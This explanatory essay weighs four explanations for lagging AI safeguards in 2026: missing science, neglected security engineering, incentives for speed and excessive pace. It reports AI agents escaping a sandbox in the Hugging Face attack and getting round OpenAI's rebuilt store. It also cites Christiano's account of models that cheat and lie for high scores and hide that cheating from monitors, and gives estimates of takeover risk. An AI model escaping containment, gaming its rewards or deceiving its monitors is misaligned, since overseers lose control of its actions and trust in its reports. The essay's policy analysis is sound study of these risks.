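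The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) from Stanford HAI, which hosts AI100, gives some support to the idea that safeguards lag. It counts 362 documented AI incidents, up 55% from 233 in 2024. AI also has more users, and journalists look harder for such stories, so the increase does not show that AI has become more dangerous per use. Stronger evidence of a lag is that nearly all leading developers publish their results on tests of ability, while few report consistently on tests of safety and fairness. Explanations for this difference vary. Good tests may be lacking, or the companies may prefer not to publish the results.

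### Missing science

Bengio and colleagues put gaps in scientific understanding first among the obstacles they list. On this view, a company with good intentions, plenty of money and no rivals still could not predict how its next model will behave, because nobody has a reliable way to do so. It could hire more testers, but they would only test for failures that somebody had thought of. Stanford HAI cites research in which improving one desirable quality, such as safety, made another, such as accuracy, worse. An engineer who understood the system could predict such side effects.

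Paul Christiano goes further. He helped invent the method of training models on human ratings and headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces lectures in which he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

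If missing science is the main cause, even the most careful companies will keep being surprised, including by products released with every known protection switched on. It would count against this explanation if, for several generations of models, a developer published an upper limit on how often some dangerous behaviour would occur before releasing each model, and outside checks found the true rate below that limit. OpenAI's simulations of real use are a step towards such predictions for common failures, but not for rare ones.

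Missing science may explain why the best companies cannot give guarantees, but it cannot explain why others lag so far behind them. All developers have access to roughly the same published science, yet Gray Swan found that some companies' models cheat far more often than others', and FAR.AI found a similar gap in resistance to jailbreaks.

### Neglected security engineering

Another group of writers argues that the incidents of 2026 show AI companies skipped precautions other industries have used for decades. Two authors in Breakthrough Journal, who come from environmental and technology policy and claim no special knowledge of AI, make this case about the Hugging Face attack. They blame impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power, a poorly secured sandbox, disabled safeguards and training that had rewarded undetected cheating. The agents then used methods that human hackers have used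 for years. The two authors see no need to explain any of this by supposing that machines have wills of their own.

They also argue that every high-profile incident occurred in tests designed to push models to their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. They compare the tests to flights of prototype aircraft, which engineers push to extremes to learn how they fail.

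Bloomberg's editorial writers reach a similar conclusion in *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (The Korea Times, October 2026). They attribute the incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering that companies can reduce with standard sandbox controls and continuous monitoring. They also say that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests even as they become more capable. They still want Congress to require confidential reports of dangerous capabilities and incidents, clarify who is liable for harm, and pay for alignment research and government testing.

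Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, is harsher about the companies. In IT Brew's *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology*, she says that data practices, access control and basic cybersecurity are "apparently an afterthought to many people building the technology". If she is right, talk of mysterious new dangers helps the companies, because it makes problems caused by ordinary carelessness seem like bad luck.

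This explanation makes the clearest prediction of the four. Serious incidents should become rare once companies isolate their tests properly, limit what agents can reach and stop suspicious runs automatically, even without any advance in the science of alignment. It would count against this explanation if a model escaped from a sandbox that independent experts had tested and approved, or if a released product did serious harm that nobody had requested while its protections were on.

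The evidence so far is mixed. A stricter design would have avoided the outside connection through which the Hugging Face agents escaped. But agents also got through OpenAI's rebuilt software store within about a day, and when the company later attacked its own research systems, it found previously unknown flaws. All software has unknown flaws, so a supporter can still call this ordinary security work. But AI agents try to get out, which people inside a bank's network usually don't, and they get much better at it with each new model.

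The aircraft comparison also supports stricter containment than OpenAI had, since test pilots do not fly prototypes over crowded cities. The Breakthrough account also includes a problem separate from containment, which is that training can reward hidden cheating. To prevent this, a developer has to detect the cheating, and researchers are still working out how to do that reliably. Continuous monitoring has the same weakness when it relies on models' written reasoning.

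### Rewards for speed

Saeri and colleagues attribute the lag in safeguards mainly to incentives. A developer that slows down to test its model or protect it from theft bears the burden alone, while most of the benefit goes to others. Economists call it moral hazard when those who control a risk do not bear its consequences.

Suppose, for example, that a month of extra testing would cost a company $500 million in lost sales and prevent an average of $2 billion in harm, of which the company itself would have paid $100 million through lawsuits and lost customers. The testing would prevent four times as much harm as it costs, but it would leave the company $400 million worse off. The company would have a financial reason to test only if the law made it pay for more than a quarter of the harm.

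Safety-conscious staff do not remove this pressure, because a company that keeps losing sales to rivals will have less influence over AI development. Governments face similar pressure. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the AI100 panel found that years of international safety talks had made no progress, and criticised the United States and China for treating AI as a competition they must win. Saeri and colleagues worry that developers' safeguards and government rules could weaken together, since a company under pressure has a reason to lobby for weaker rules. They also warn that when many organisations share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others.

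If incentives are the main cause, safeguards should be stronger against failures that hurt the company itself than against failures that hurt other people. Binding rules that cost all competitors about the same should also lead companies to improve safeguards quickly with existing methods. It would count against this explanation if developers under strict, well-enforced rules still could not control their models, or if a laboratory with no commercial rivals did no better.

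The large gaps between companies and the low scores for governance practices that other industries have had for decades point more to incentives than to missing science. But companies do not always choose speed. OpenAI gave up the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra and stopped training for 11 days. Those decisions are compatible with self-interest, since customers avoid a product that ignores its instructions, but they show that the market does not always reward releasing first.

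### Development too fast for any safety process

Some AI company leaders now blame the speed of development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve their own successors. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others.

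Four days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly resigned, accusing the company of being careless with the danger its models pose. According to the Bloomberg editorial, several of his former colleagues agreed with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Professor Ram Bala of Santa Clara University told IT Brew that such warnings were overblown, though he too thinks the models are becoming more capable and that this raises the risk of bad outcomes.

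The argument about pace does not depend on the risk of extinction. People need time to find a fault, understand it, repair it and test the repair. Suppose this takes six months from a model's release. If a new model appears every four months, the work ends two months after the next model's release. If one appears every two months, the work ends just as the third successor comes out. A company can do everything correctly and still always have its best evidence about a model it has already replaced.

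Christiano accepts this and draws the most urgent conclusion, that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they must. He expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This is a personal judgment, and the Delphi study's cautions about the estimates of its 272 experts apply at least as much to his.

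If pace is the main cause, even well-run companies will fall further behind as releases speed up, and extra time will improve safeguards. OpenAI's discovery of flaws during its September pause is a small example of extra time helping. The explanation would be weaker if safeguards improved faster than capabilities without any slowdown. There is some evidence of this too. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed about 40 times as long to break one model's biological safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. AI can also shorten the safety process, as when Claude found remedies for ten known failures. In the example above, a company that cut its safety process from six months to one would keep up even with a release every two months.

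### Objections to a slowdown

Opponents of slowing down have several reasons. IT Brew points out that nobody has explained exactly how a slowdown would work. Ibrahim sees the companies' calls for pacing and outside checks as a way of avoiding their own responsibility, since a company that believes it is moving too fast can slow down by itself. The companies answer that a rival would then overtake them, which is the incentive problem again. According to Breakthrough, some critics suspect the companies of wanting relief from their enormous spending.

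A company that slows down also takes longer to deliver useful products, and the Bloomberg writers argue that progress with any new technology requires taking risks. If open-weight models are about six months behind, as Casper estimates, a year's pause by the leading closed developers would give open-weight developers time to catch up. Supporters of a pause therefore want an agreement that includes China. Such an agreement would need some way to check that each side was complying.

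In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think it is too slow. President Trump opposes both pacing AI development and binding rules, and can veto a bill. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and up to 40 in the House to override a veto. Wiblin, who supports strong action, expects narrower measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection to have a better chance.

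### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute that there is too little time to develop safeguards. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as an important technology of the same kind as electricity and the internet. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hospitals, courts and power companies will also adopt AI slowly, for good reasons, which leaves time to find faults and write rules.

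Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the model is the best place for safeguards. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot determine whether the user is a marketer or a scammer, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the links. They therefore prefer defences throughout society to restrictions on who may develop AI.

Economic evidence gives their view some support. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel finds no effects of AI yet in national economic data or in companies' returns, and concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way". Evidence on jobs is mixed. Infobae reports a Stanford finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had followed that of their peers in less exposed work. A Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours.

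The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people already use chatbots for medical and legal questions without waiting for institutions to approve them. More importantly, it argued, a company that builds AI can use it in its own research at once, so capabilities could rise very quickly before hospitals or factories have changed at all. The 2026 Hugging Face attack strengthens this second point, because the model behind most of it had never been released and slow public adoption therefore did nothing to delay the harm.

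Narayanan and Kapoor's view is consistent with the attack on Hugging Face if such attacks remain security failures that victims can detect and repair, as Hugging Face did. Their view would be much harder to defend if models inside a few companies caused severe harm before society had widely adopted them, or if most professions changed within a few years.

### What better containment would settle

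The four explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different results from the same remedy. The predictions below are inferences from the arguments, since most of their proponents have not stated their views as predictions.

| Main cause | Better containment alone | Strict common rules for all developers | Six more months between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing science | Fewer escapes, but models still misbehave inside the sandbox and in products | Companies comply, yet tests still fail to predict behaviour | Helps only if research finds new methods |
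| Neglected engineering | Ends most serious incidents | Helps if the rules require known controls | Little gain unless companies spend the time on security |
| Rewards for speed | Companies install it after a scandal, then let it weaken | Quick improvement, most of all at the weakest companies | Pressure returns as soon as the delay ends |
| Excessive pace | Works until a more capable model finds a way round | Rules fall behind the models | Safeguards catch up |

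Containment is already being tested, as OpenAI has run its frontier training without internet access since October. A year without an escape would favour the engineering explanation, but the number of attempts also matters. If agents try to escape as often as before and fail, containment has improved but the models' behaviour has not. If attempts become rare, and monitors can be trusted to detect them, the developer has also made progress on behaviour. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if companies publish how many runs they conducted and how many escape attempts they found, including failed ones.

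The effect of common rules may take longer to see. The EU's duties apply to every developer that offers a general-purpose model there, so if incentives were the obstacle, the companies with the weakest safeguards should improve most. Their next results in tests such as FAR.AI's would be some evidence of whether this is true, although a company can also improve for other reasons, such as losing customers after a bad score.
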